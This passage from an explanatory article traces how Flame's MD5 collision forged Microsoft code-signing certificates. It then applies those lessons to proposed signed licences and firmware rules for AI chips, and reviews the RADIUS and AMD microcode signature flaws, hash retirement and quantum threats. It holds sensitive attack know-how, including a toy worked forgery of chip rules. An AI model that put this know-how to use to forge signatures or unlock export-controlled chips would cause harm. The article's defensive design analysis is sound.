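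But this was possible only on networks where an attacker could already intercept traffic between the computers and Microsoft. Everywhere else, Windows Update still delivered genuine files, and computers that had installed the patch rejected everything signed under the licensing hierarchy. Windows Update could therefore still protect most of the computers that relied on it, if Microsoft acted before other attackers copied the method.

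Microsoft published the thumbprints of the three certificates for anyone who did not want to rely on the update channel. A thumbprint is a hash that identifies a certificate, so an administrator could use it to find each certificate and move it to the untrusted store by hand. An administrator who suspected the local network could read the thumbprints over another connection. Chips would need some equivalent of this manual method.

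The order of the repairs also reduced the risk. The first update, which Microsoft described as "simple and straightforward", only added three entries to a list. The second, the hardening, would replace the update client itself, and a fault in it might have left computers unable to receive further updates. Microsoft therefore waited for "broad adoption" of the first update so that the second would not interfere with it.

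Microsoft probably had another reason to wait, which it did not mention. The old client had to install its own replacement, and an attacker could have supplied a false one until the first update was in place and made the licensing certificates invalid.

Microsoft judged the adoption broad enough after three days but gave no figure. Reavey wrote that Microsoft had also withheld the details of the collision until most customers were protected. This precaution protected customers less than it seems, because Microsoft had already disclosed the easier attack. It said on 3 June that licence certificates could sign code, and on 4 June that an attacker could do this without a collision. Those two facts were more useful to copycats than an account of an MD5 attack that few people could have repeated. Microsoft could hardly have kept them secret, since customers needed to know how urgent the update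 was.

Problems with the server update support Microsoft's caution. In comments on Microsoft's announcement, *Further Hardening of WSUS Now Available* (2012), administrators complained that their update servers had crashed or would not start, and some had to rebuild them. Microsoft then published instructions for the common problems. Anonymous comments are not enough to establish how many servers failed, but a similar fault in the first update could have stopped the revocation from reaching whole companies.

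### A separate root and a stricter client

Microsoft's new licensing hierarchy corrected the design errors described earlier. It has its own root, which Windows clients do not trust, so nothing signed under it can pass as Microsoft software on an ordinary computer. Its certificates also carry a new EKU that permits only licensing. Either change would have stopped Flame's attack, and having both protects Microsoft if it gets one wrong again.

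The certificates in the new hierarchy use SHA-1, which is stronger than MD5. Cryptographers already considered SHA-1 weak, though nobody produced a collision until 2017. Microsoft (2013) announced the next year that outside CAs would have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites and code after 1 January 2016. The choice mattered little for licensing, because an attacker who repeated Flame's collision there would have obtained only a certificate from a root that Windows clients do not trust.

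Microsoft's *Update to Windows Update, WSUS Coming This Week* says the Windows Update client would trust only files signed with a new certificate, which Microsoft would use solely to protect updates to the client. This closed the route Flame had taken by posing as a new version of the client. Qualys describes the new certificate as covering all updates for Windows and Microsoft applications, but Microsoft's narrower description is more likely to be right.

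According to Qualys, this certificate also used SHA-1. A weak hash function would have done more harm here than in the licensing branch, but it would have been harder to exploit, because anyone could request a licence certificate, whereas Microsoft had no reason to sign update files from outsiders.

The second change strengthened the connection between the client and the update servers "in a similar way". Microsoft did not explain the phrase, but a known problem with the server update suggests what it meant. Many companies inspect encrypted traffic with a device that sits between their computers and the internet and presents its own certificates, which the companies have set their computers to trust. Microsoft's *An update for Windows Server Update Services 3.0 Service Pack 2* told these companies to exempt Windows Update from inspection. Apparently the updated software no longer accepted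 a certificate just because the computer trusted its issuer. The same article says the company server would trust only files issued by the Microsoft Update CA.

Microsoft's *Unauthorized Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2012) reported that a routine review had found certificate authorities whose storage did not meet the company's security recommendations. Microsoft replaced them, although it knew of no misuse. The minimum key length would also have ruled out the 512-bit licence certificate that Ryan examined.

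### When Windows stopped accepting MD5

None of the repairs of June 2012 stopped Windows from accepting MD5 in other certificates. Microsoft released an optional update to restrict this use of MD5 in August 2013, fourteen months after the advisory on Flame, and the update reached most computers automatically six months later (Microsoft, 2013). Microsoft (2013) said that its work on certificates was not a response to any specific incident, and that the delay gave customers time to find and replace their own MD5 certificates. Windows 8.1 had the restriction built in.

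With the update installed, Windows rejects a certificate if any certificate in its chain below the root uses MD5. The restriction applies only to website, code-signing and time-stamp certificates that chain to roots in Microsoft's root programme, so it does not affect companies' private CAs. It also does not apply to Windows XP. A Microsoft support article (2013) lists exceptions for programs signed before March 2009, four time-stamp certificates and two code-signing CAs.

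This rule would probably have blocked Flame's downloader on Vista and Windows 7, since the attackers signed it in December 2010 and every certificate in its chain used MD5. This is not certain, because Ryan says Microsoft's own roots were not formally part of the root programme. But Microsoft exempted two CAs from the rule, and one was "Microsoft Mobile Device Privileged Component PCA". It would have had little reason to exempt that CA if the rule did not apply to its own certificates.

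## Signed policies for AI chips, and where a forged one could enter

Microsoft could repair Windows Update through Windows Update because almost all users wanted the repair. The proposals for AI chips also use a signature, a key built into the device and sometimes a chain of certificates, but some chip holders would be glad if the signature check failed. Chips that obey limits signed by a government are still only a proposal, but the designs are detailed enough to show where a forged policy could enter.

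### Licences that run out

In January 2024 two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published reports proposing offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a minimal design for this that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.

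A licence in this design is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the ID of the chip and the ID of the licence. A regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip that runs 1.5 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, or has used up its allowance, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks that:

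1. the chip ID in the licence is its own;
2. the licence ID is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
3. the allowance is reasonable, for instance not negative;
4. the signature matches the regulator's public key.

If the licence is valid, the chip records the licence's ID, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally until the meter reaches zero. Without a valid licence, the chip will not compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper on the same idea, also allows for the chip to keep running at reduced capacity instead.

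The design depends on two private keys. The regulator uses one to sign licences, and the manufacturer uses the other to sign the firmware, which contains the public key the chip uses to check those licences. Anyone who could forge firmware could therefore replace the regulator's public key with their own and sign their own licences. Petrie warns that both private keys need protection, and that an attacker might recruit an employee of the manufacturer instead of stealing its key.

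The check on licence IDs needs memory that the owner cannot reset. Petrie suggests fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but not restore. A chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and 100 were free, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. A chip without such memory could instead create a request containing fresh random data each time it starts. The owner would pass the request to the regulator, which would sign and return it.

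Petrie thought in 2024 that a manufacturer could deploy the firmware version of the design within a year, because Nvidia's documentation implied that its H100 chip already verified its firmware and rejected older releases. He accepted that the design would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware, but expected such attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

### Rules that a group of states could change

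*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions passing in and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor could certify facts about the work, such as that training a model used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a valid licence for large jobs.

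New rules would arrive as firmware and software updates. The proposal leaves open who would sign them, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. In the international version, some key states or a large majority of the participants would have to sign each change. The guarantee processor would require a new update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if none came. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the system would erase the chip's private key and could also destroy the chip.

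*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers modifications to existing hardware as well as new designs. One option has a server's network card do the guarantee processor's job. Petrie and colleagues expect the full system to take several years and early versions to compromise on security.

### What Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act do

Nvidia already runs a signed channel in the opposite direction, from the chip to the company. Its Fleet Intelligence service monitors graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in customers' data centres. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, and the GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to an Nvidia root certificate. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns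 a pass or a fail. The program on the customer's server cannot change the GPU's settings. The integrity check works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

The service also estimates where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses data from the server and the communication delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but he cannot make it look closer,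 because the signal cannot travel faster than light. But somebody who copied the chip's private key, or forged a certificate for the chip, could have another device near the server reply in its place while the real chip was in another country.

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. It became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, and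 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing it.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling, was still not law in early December 2026. Members of the House introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of that bill already contained the Act and that the White House had not endorsed it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) says the Senate's version came from its Armed Services Committee, while the full House had passed its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,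 2026) says lawmakers were circulating revised wording.

On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. He wants tighter controls, so his estimate may be optimistic.

Accounts differ on what the Act would require. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story, says that chipmakers would have to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also describes location verification as compulsory, but it relies on a press release from a House committee that supports the bill. ZDNet Korea's *Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs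 Committee* (2026), which follows a Bloomberg report, says that the text approved in March does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that existing security practices can count as compliance. The revised wording may settle the question. Either way, chips and their makers would send information to the government. None of these accounts describes a government key that chips would have to obey.

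The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), also suggests a modest scheme. It puts the spending Congress would need to approve at $12 million up to 2031, which would hardly pay for an office that licensed every advanced chip.

### The chip channel compared with Windows Update in 2010

| Feature | Windows Update in 2010 | Proposed channel to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
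| Person who holds the device | Usually wants genuine updates | May want to escape the limits |
| Control of the network | Flame had to redirect the victim's traffic | The owner already has it |
| What the signature covers | A program, but not the order to install it | A licence for one chip, or rules for many |
| Signers the device accepts | Any with a code-signing certificate under a Microsoft root | One regulator, or an agreed group of states |
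| Old but genuine items | Archives from 2005 still had valid signatures | Licence IDs and firmware versions can only go up |
| Effect if nothing arrives | The computer keeps working | The chip stops |

A smuggler who wants to unlock his own chips does not need a man-in-the-middle attack, because he can write the file to the chip's server himself. An encrypted connection to the regulator would not help, because encryption protects data from outsiders and he is at one end of the connection. The risk that the holder is the attacker is real. *I need to be more careful* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China.

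An owner can also refuse updates, so a smuggler with a working forgery would keep his chips away from any update that blocked it. Expiring licences are meant to deal with this, since a chip stops working if it receives no new licence. But a forged licence could last for centuries, and then the owner would never need to contact the regulator again. Petrie's check that the allowance is reasonable is therefore more important than it seems, and the chip needs a definite maximum to apply it.

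In other respects the proposals are stricter than Windows was. Petrie's chip accepts only licences that verify under one public key, whereas Windows accepted any suitable certificate chain below a root. Each licence also states which chip it is for and how much it allows, so nobody can reuse a genuine one in another context, as Stone and Chapman reused PsExec.

### Where the owner's own data reaches the signer

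Flame's makers could use a collision only because Microsoft signed something they had helped to write. Attackers have no such opening when the signers write the rules themselves, however much the attackers know about those rules. Open development weakens this protection slightly. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be open source so that rival states can inspect it, but an outsider could then try to create an opening by proposing a change that includes a table of random-looking numbers. The signers would have to ask where every such table came from.

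Licences are more exposed because owners ask for them. Petrie suggests that an owner could send the regulator a list of chip IDs by email or through a website, possibly with details such as the owner's name, purpose and location. The owner can choose almost nothing in the signed file if the regulator looks up each ID in the manufacturer's records and includes nothing else from the application, but can choose a great deal if the regulator copies in those details.

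The variant for chips without secure memory is more like Microsoft's licensing service. The regulator would immediately sign requests from approved chips, and each request would contain random data. The owner carries the request to the regulator and could replace the random data with data he had computed, which a person reading the request would not notice. A strict limit on the length of the random data would make forgery much harder. Flame's attack needed 267 bytes of computed data, and a 32-byte random value is too short for even one near-collision block.

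Device certificates raise the same problem if the manufacturer issues them after the sale. A certificate created in the factory contains nothing from the customer. But if a server or chip generates a key at the customer's site and requests a certificate online, the issuer signs a public key that the requester made. The licence servers got their certificates this way, and Flame's makers hid their computed blocks in the public key of the sibling certificate.

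### A hypothetical licence office

Suppose a Chip Licence Office issues licences automatically and signs them with the same key it uses to sign rules for all chips. Every item it signs has ten digits, and the hash is again the last digit of their sum. An owner requests a seven-day licence for chip 4173 and supplies his own invoice number, which the office copies into the licence. He has also written a set of rules that the office has never seen.

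| Field | Licence the office signs | Rules the owner wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Type (1 = licence, 2 = rules) | 1 | 2 |
| Chip (0000 = every chip) | 4173 | 0000 |
| Days allowed (000 = no limit) | 007 | 000 |
| Invoice number | 09 | 00 |
| Sum of the digits | 32 | 2 |
| Hash | 2 | 2 |

The office signs the hash, 2, with the private key from the earlier example. It raises 2 to the seventh power, divides the result, 128, by 33 and gets the remainder 29, which is the signature. The owner copies this signature onto his rules. A chip checks it by raising 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash of the owner's rules, so the chip accepts them. Every chip that receives these rules now has no time limit.

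The owner picked 09 as his invoice number because it made the hashes equal. The toy function is so weak that he could have adjusted his rules afterwards instead. With MD5, he would need an invoice field long enough to hold several computed blocks, and he would have to predict everything before it correctly, as Flame's makers did.

The type field did not protect the chips, because it is part of the signed data and the owner could write a 2 there. Flame's makers were able to remove the Hydra extension for the same reason. If the office signed licences with one key and rules with another, and chips accepted rules only under the rules key, the forgery would fail. Separate keys would reduce the harm but not remove it, because the owner could still make one licence collide with another and give chip 4173 a licence for 999 days, which would be useful to a smuggler.

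### What a forged policy could do

A forgery that loosens limits benefits the person who holds the chip, so no victim is likely to report it. The regulator would have to notice that an owner had stopped requesting licences, or find the chips running during an inspection. Each of Petrie's licences applies to one chip, so an attacker forging licences would need one for every chip. If the channel used a hash function as weak as MD5 and each collision cost the $5,000 that Sotirov assumed per attempt for Flame, unlocking 10,000 chips this way would cost $50 million. A forged certificate with signing rights would unlock them all for $5,000, because its holder could sign any number of licences. Petrie's design avoids this by having the chip check licences directly against the regulator's key.

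A hostile state would have reason to disable other people's chips, and it may not need a forgery to do so. Chips that depend on regular licences stop if somebody blocks the deliveries or takes the regulator offline for long enough. A stock of unused licences would keep an honest data centre running, but Petrie treats stockpiling as a way for owners to evade a halt, and suggests that regulators demand proof that owners have used their old licences. A regulator therefore cannot fully protect honest data centres from interruptions and also prevent owners from evading a halt.

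Requiring each new licence to have a higher ID than the last creates another risk. If a chip accepted one forged licence with the highest possible ID, it would reject all later genuine ones as old. The damage would be permanent if the chip stored the ID in fuses. A mistake by the regulator could have the same effect. Petrie's checks would catch an absurd allowance but not an absurd ID, so a chip should also limit how far the ID can jump.

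Petrie and colleagues separate flexHEG's tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This separation protects chips from remote destruction, but a forged set of rules could still forbid all work. They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. These could let owners keep some use of their chips after such a forgery.

Planting code is the closest parallel to what Flame did. A licence with three numbers cannot carry a program, so an attacker who forged one would also need an error in the software that reads it. A flexHEG update, however, is firmware, and a forged one would run on a processor that can see everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It could copy a company's models. It could also certify false claims about what the chip had done, so states that had agreed to limit their AI development could no longer trust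 each other's reports. This is the most serious of the three harms, because whoever controls the firmware can also loosen limits and disable chips.

### The argument over updatable rules

Petrie and colleagues argue that rules for AI chips will have to change over time because nobody knows yet which uses will prove dangerous, and that states could not renegotiate a treaty each time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that firmware can add controls without a physical redesign, though it does not expect perfect security and treats such controls as a supplement to export rules. According to the findings in the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025), security mechanisms may also allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Petrie thinks manufacturers might accept offline licensing if it let them sell to customers they now have to refuse.

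A rule built permanently into the circuits has no signer whom an attacker could impersonate, but nobody can change it if the limit proves mistaken or a flaw lets owners avoid it. A chip whose limits are fixed only in firmware is no safer than one with updatable rules, because a forged firmware update could remove those limits. Permanent limits make sense for a few simple things that are unlikely to change, such as the largest allowance a single licence may grant, but most of what flexHEG is supposed to do could not work that way.

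Nvidia objects to building in such controls at all. In August 2025, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, and that no secret backdoor could be a good one (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The objection to secrecy does not apply to flexHEG, whose designers want to publish everything, but the concern about hackers still does. Flame supports that concern, since Flame's makers found a signing permission that Microsoft had never meant to grant.

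But Nvidia's chips already accept firmware signed by Nvidia, and anyone who could forge that signature might do much of what the company fears. The added risk comes from new signers, new automatic services, and commands for stopping a chip, which an attacker would otherwise have to write himself. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off. Nvidia has since changed its position, but only on tracking. Fleet Intelligence reads and reports data, so requiring it is consistent with opposing a kill switch.

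The other objection is that the legitimate signers could abuse the system. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that it could require several major states to approve every rule, and that a version which only verifies claims would give governments no new power to coerce. Both answers are reasonable, though the verification-only version could not stop a state or company that ignores the rules. Requiring several signatures also protects against a stolen key, since a thief would need several keys. It would not by itself protect against a collision. If five states signed the same hash, an attacker with one pair of colliding files could transfer all five signatures to the forged file.

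## Choosing and retiring signature algorithms in chips

An AI chip sold today may still be checking signatures in five years, and cryptographers may break its signature method before then. Dropping a broken method is hard because old signatures stay in use. Stevens pointed out that a device which still accepts a weak algorithm cannot distinguish an old signature from a recent forgery. It also cannot check whether every signer has stopped using the algorithm. Flame's makers exploited both problems, since Windows accepted MD5 to support old signatures and the overlooked licensing service was still producing new MD5 signatures.

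When Microsoft later restricted MD5 signatures in an update, it exempted programs signed before March 2009, as the company's *MD5 Signature Hash Deprecation and Your Infrastructure* (David, 2013) describes. This exemption is safe only if a forger cannot choose the date, so Windows relies on time stamps, in which a separate service signs the program's signature together with the current time. Today, a forger cannot get a stamp dated 2008 unless the stamping service's own certificate depends on MD5, which is presumably why the same update restricted time-stamping certificates.

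Microsoft's advisory words the exception more broadly, saying the update "does not affect binaries signed by certificates using a MD5 hash algorithm". Taken literally, that exception would have let Flame's downloader through. David's version is more specific and matches Microsoft's support article, so the advisory probably means only older programs.

AI chips could avoid most of this. Microsoft could not re-sign programs that other companies had published over many years, but a regulator could re-sign all its current rules in a day, and licences expire anyway. Once a chip had a new algorithm, it could reject all signatures made with the old one. It would be harder to get the new algorithm into chips whose owners may prefer the old one.

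### How long MD5 and SHA-1 took to retire

| Event | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1991 | 1995 |
| First published attack that cast serious doubt on it | 1993 | 2005 |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| First chosen-prefix collision | 2007 | 2020 |
| Refusal in common software | Windows, automatically from 2014 | Web browsers, 2017 |

Suppose a manufacturer chose MD5 for a chip's policy signatures in early 2004, before anyone had found a collision. The chip went on sale in 2006 and worked for five years, the period in Petrie's fuse example. The chosen-prefix collision appeared in the chip's second year, the false certificate authority in its third, and Flame's makers obtained Microsoft's signature in its fifth. The chip's owner would have scrapped it about three years before Windows began to refuse MD5 certificates automatically.

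SHA-1 is taking even longer to retire. In 2006 NIST, the American standards institute, told federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 functions for them after 2010. NIST's list of uses still allowed after 2010 did not include checking signatures until September 2012, when it added "verifying old digital signatures and time stamps", so NIST seems to have had the verifier's problem too. In December 2022 NIST announced a plan to end the remaining uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the attack that started the process.

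Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, blame the delay in abandoning SHA-1 on the cost of migration and the lack of a convincing attack. More than a decade passed before anyone computed an actual collision, and ordinary collisions are hard to exploit. Dark Reading reports that Microsoft has dropped SHA-1 from Windows Update.

Leurent and Peyrin carried out the convincing attack on SHA-1 in 2020. They rented 900 gaming graphics cards for two months and paid $75,000. They estimated that repeating the attack would cost $45,000, because rents had fallen and they had wasted some time. The computation takes about 2^63.4 runs of SHA-1, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a 160-bit hash should require. They used the result to make two PGP keys, one with the victim's name and the other with the attacker's name and picture. PGP users sign each other's keys to vouch for their owners,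 and a signature on the attacker's key was also valid for the key in the victim's name.

Two months would have been too slow for Flame's makers, who had to predict the certificate's serial number and time before starting the computation. Finishing in three days would have taken about 18,000 of the same cards. The PGP attack had no such deadline, because PGP hashes the signer's date after the key and the name. An issuer that puts unpredictable data at the start of everything it signs is therefore much harder to attack, even if it uses a weak hash function.

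A chosen-prefix collision broke each hash function 14 or 15 years after the first serious attack on it. A chip maker that reacted to that first attack would have had time to replace its five-year chips twice. One that waited for the first ordinary collision would have had only three years for either function. Two hash functions of similar design are a small sample, but they suggest that the time to start replacing an algorithm is when the first theoretical attack appears.

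### MD5 outside signatures

A product can still depend on an algorithm after its signatures stop using it. In August 2022 Microsoft fixed a fault in CryptoAPI, the part of Windows that checks certificates, which the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported. Peled and Rozenshein (2023) explain the fault in *Exploiting a Critical Spoofing Vulnerability in Windows CryptoAPI*. To save time, a program could have Windows cache certificates that it had already checked. Windows then compared the MD5 thumbprint of each new certificate with those in the cache. If two thumbprints matched, Windows treated the certificates as identical and skipped the check on the new one.

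If software uses a weak hash to recognize certificates it has already verified, an attacker with two colliding certificates could get the false one accepted, even if the genuine certificate's signature used a sound hash function. Microsoft fixed this flaw by comparing the complete certificates. A chip would have the same flaw if it kept a list of rules it had already verified and identified them by a weak or shortened hash.

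Few programs were exposed, because Windows does not cache certificates in this way by default. The only vulnerable programs that Peled and Rozenshein found were versions of the Chrome browser up to 48 and others built on the same code. In January 2023, five months after the fix was released, fewer than 1 percent of the data-centre machines the researchers could see had it.

MD5 lasted longer still in RADIUS, the protocol by which a router or a company's Wi-Fi asks a central server whether to let somebody in. The server protects its answer with a hash:

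protection value = MD5(answer followed by secret)

Only the server and the router know the secret, but the server copies some data from the request into its answer and hashes the answer with the secret at the end. An attacker can add data to the request, computed so that a refusal and an acceptance collide before the secret is added. Appending the same secret to both keeps their hashes equal, so the attacker can put the refusal's hash on a forged acceptance without knowing the secret. *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this attack.

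Each request contains a fresh random value, so the attacker must find the collision while the router waits. The public tool had a one-in-four chance of finishing within 85 minutes on one fast computer. After improvements, the same computer needed 30 minutes, and a cluster of 47 mostly old machines took less than five minutes in about 16 percent of successful runs. Routers usually wait 30 to 60 seconds, so the demonstration was too slow for the usual settings, but Goldberg and colleagues expect graphics processors or special hardware to be tens to hundreds of times faster.

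Goldberg and colleagues notified 86 vendors of their MD5 attack on RADIUS. A year earlier, the lead developer of the most widely used RADIUS software had called the lack of good attacks "a testament to the design of RADIUS". Goldberg's team thinks that when nobody has published an attack on a use of MD5, cryptographers probably haven't examined it closely. This applies even more to chips, because outsiders often cannot read their signature-checking code.

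RADIUS already had a better protection value, based on HMAC. HMAC mixes in the secret before the data as well as after it, so an attacker who does not know the secret cannot calculate the intermediate hash values needed for a collision. The standard made this value optional for ordinary logins, and many products did not require it.

### The signature check in AMD's processors

AMD's case is the most relevant to AI chips, because the fault was in a processor's check of its own manufacturer's signature. AMD's processors contain microcode, built-in instructions that AMD can patch, and should load only patches that AMD has signed. In 2024, engineers at Google found that AMD's Zen processors would also load patches AMD had not signed. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes their explanation at length.

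AMD's signature covered a short value computed from the patch, as signatures usually do, but the processor computed it with CMAC, which is not a hash function. CMAC is a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use it to notice when an outsider has altered a message. It works through the data block by block with a cipher:

new running value = Encrypt(key, old running value ⊕ next block)

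The operation ⊕ combines two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The chain looks like MD5's, but a cipher is designed to be reversible by anyone who has the key. That person can follow the running value and calculate data that cancels the effect of any change. A hash function has no key, and CMAC was never meant to resist people who know its key.

Every processor used the same key to check patches, so anyone who extracted it from one processor could attack all the others. Google's team obtained the key from an old Zen processor and found that it was an example key printed in NIST's publication on CMAC. AMD had used it from the first generation of Zen until at least the fourth.

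The example key astonished readers of the mailing list. The same writer, signing as Alexander (2025), replied that the choice of key made no difference, because Google's team already had the key before they recognised it. He thought AMD had used CMAC without understanding its properties, and that an HMAC with a publicly known key would still have been as strong as the hash function inside it. He seems right about the key, since a random one would have delayed the attack only until somebody read it out of a processor.

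AMD's error was more damaging than Microsoft's use of MD5. Nobody can match an MD5 hash that somebody else has already fixed, so Flame's makers had to get a sibling certificate signed. Anyone who has the CMAC key can easily match a fixed value. AMD's processors used CMAC to hash AMD's public key as well as the patches, so Google's team could make new public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's. The team needed no cooperation from AMD, so AMD's care in signing offered no protection.

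The attack required administrator privileges on the computer. On a home PC this limits the danger, since an attacker with those privileges already controls the machine. But AMD's server processors have a feature called SEV-SNP, which is supposed to protect a cloud customer's data even from the company that runs the server. That company has administrator privileges, and AMD's warning lists the loss of both confidentiality and integrity for protected customers. The owner of an AI chip also has administrator privileges.

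Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a repair to computer makers on 17 December. In January, ASUS, one of those makers, mentioned the repair in its public release notes before AMD had announced anything. AMD and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report, and Google released the details a month later. In April, AMD added its fifth Zen generation to the list of affected products.

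According to AMD, the fault is in the program that loads the patches, stored in ROM that cannot be rewritten after manufacture. The repair therefore adds a patch that replaces the faulty check with one using "a custom secure hash function". A second update, to a separate security processor on the chip, ensures that the new check is in place before the main processor can load anything else. Owners have to update the computer's startup firmware and then restart the computer. A standard function such as SHA-256 would have been more reassuring, since AMD's first choice proved faulty.

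Before the announcement, a subscriber to the mailing list had asked whether an attacker could undo the repair by going back to older software. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google engineers, did not yet know. AMD's bulletin gives a partial answer. The repaired processor can give a cloud customer a signed report proving that it has the new check, and the customer can refuse to use a machine without it. This protection depends on a customer demanding the report, and a smuggler running AI chips for himself has no such customer.

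### Which hash function

Because of the birthday effect, finding a collision in a hash function with an n-bit output takes at most about 2^(n/2) computations. For SHA-256, the usual choice today and the minimum that NIST encourages where different products must work together, that is 2^128 computations. At the price Leurent and Peyrin paid per computation, such a collision would cost about 10^24 dollars, or ten billion times the world's annual economic output. Only a new mathematical attack could make it feasible. SHA-384 raises the number of computations to 2^192 with little extra work for the chip.

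Shortening a hash to save fuses would remove much of this security. Finding a collision in a SHA-256 hash cut to 128 bits takes only 2^64 runs, which would cost about $70,000 at the same prices. This matters most for files whose contents an outsider can influence, such as licences. A stored hash of the regulator's public key is safer, because an attacker who had no part in choosing the key must match a fixed value, which takes about 2^128 runs even after the cut.

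Using two weak hash functions together does not help much either. Some older versions of the encryption protocol behind HTTPS joined the MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of the data into one 288-bit hash. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a collision in both would cost $720,000, only 16 times as much as one in SHA-1 alone. The attacker finds 64 successive SHA-1 collisions. Each gives a choice of two versions, which makes 2^64 possible files with the same SHA-1 hash, and two of them probably share a 128-bit MD5 hash. The pair is at least as strong as the stronger function, but it can't be expected to be much stronger.

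### Quantum computers and the regulator's key

Even with a sound hash function, security also depends on the signature method, and most chips use RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break both. The toy key from the beginning shows how this would work for RSA. Its public key is (33, 3), and 33 is 3 × 11. Anyone who knows those factors can subtract 1 from each and multiply the results, 2 × 10, to get 20. The private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Ordinary computers cannot factor the 600-digit numbers in real keys, but a large quantum computer could. Its owner could then compute the regulator's private key and sign any rule for any chip.

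No such machine exists yet, but estimates of the size required have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume hardware far beyond the machines of the time, and they are not forecasts of when it will be built.

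Replacing signature algorithms is less urgent than replacing encryption algorithms in one respect. A spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them in twenty years, whereas a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it. Chips with a fixed verification method lose this advantage, because the maker must choose that method years before the chip goes out of use.

Signature methods that resist quantum computers already exist, and hash-based signatures are the easiest to understand. For each bit of the hash to be signed, the signer creates two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published hashes. With a 256-bit hash and 32-byte secrets, a signature is 8,192 bytes.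 The signer may use each set of secrets only once, since a second signature would reveal more secrets that a forger could combine. Practical versions such as LMS shrink the signature and join many one-time keys into a tree, so the chip needs to store only one short public key.

| Method | Public key, in bytes | Signature, in bytes | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 384 bits | 96 | 96 | No |
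| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 | 384 | No |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 56 | 1,772 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87, based on lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | Yes |

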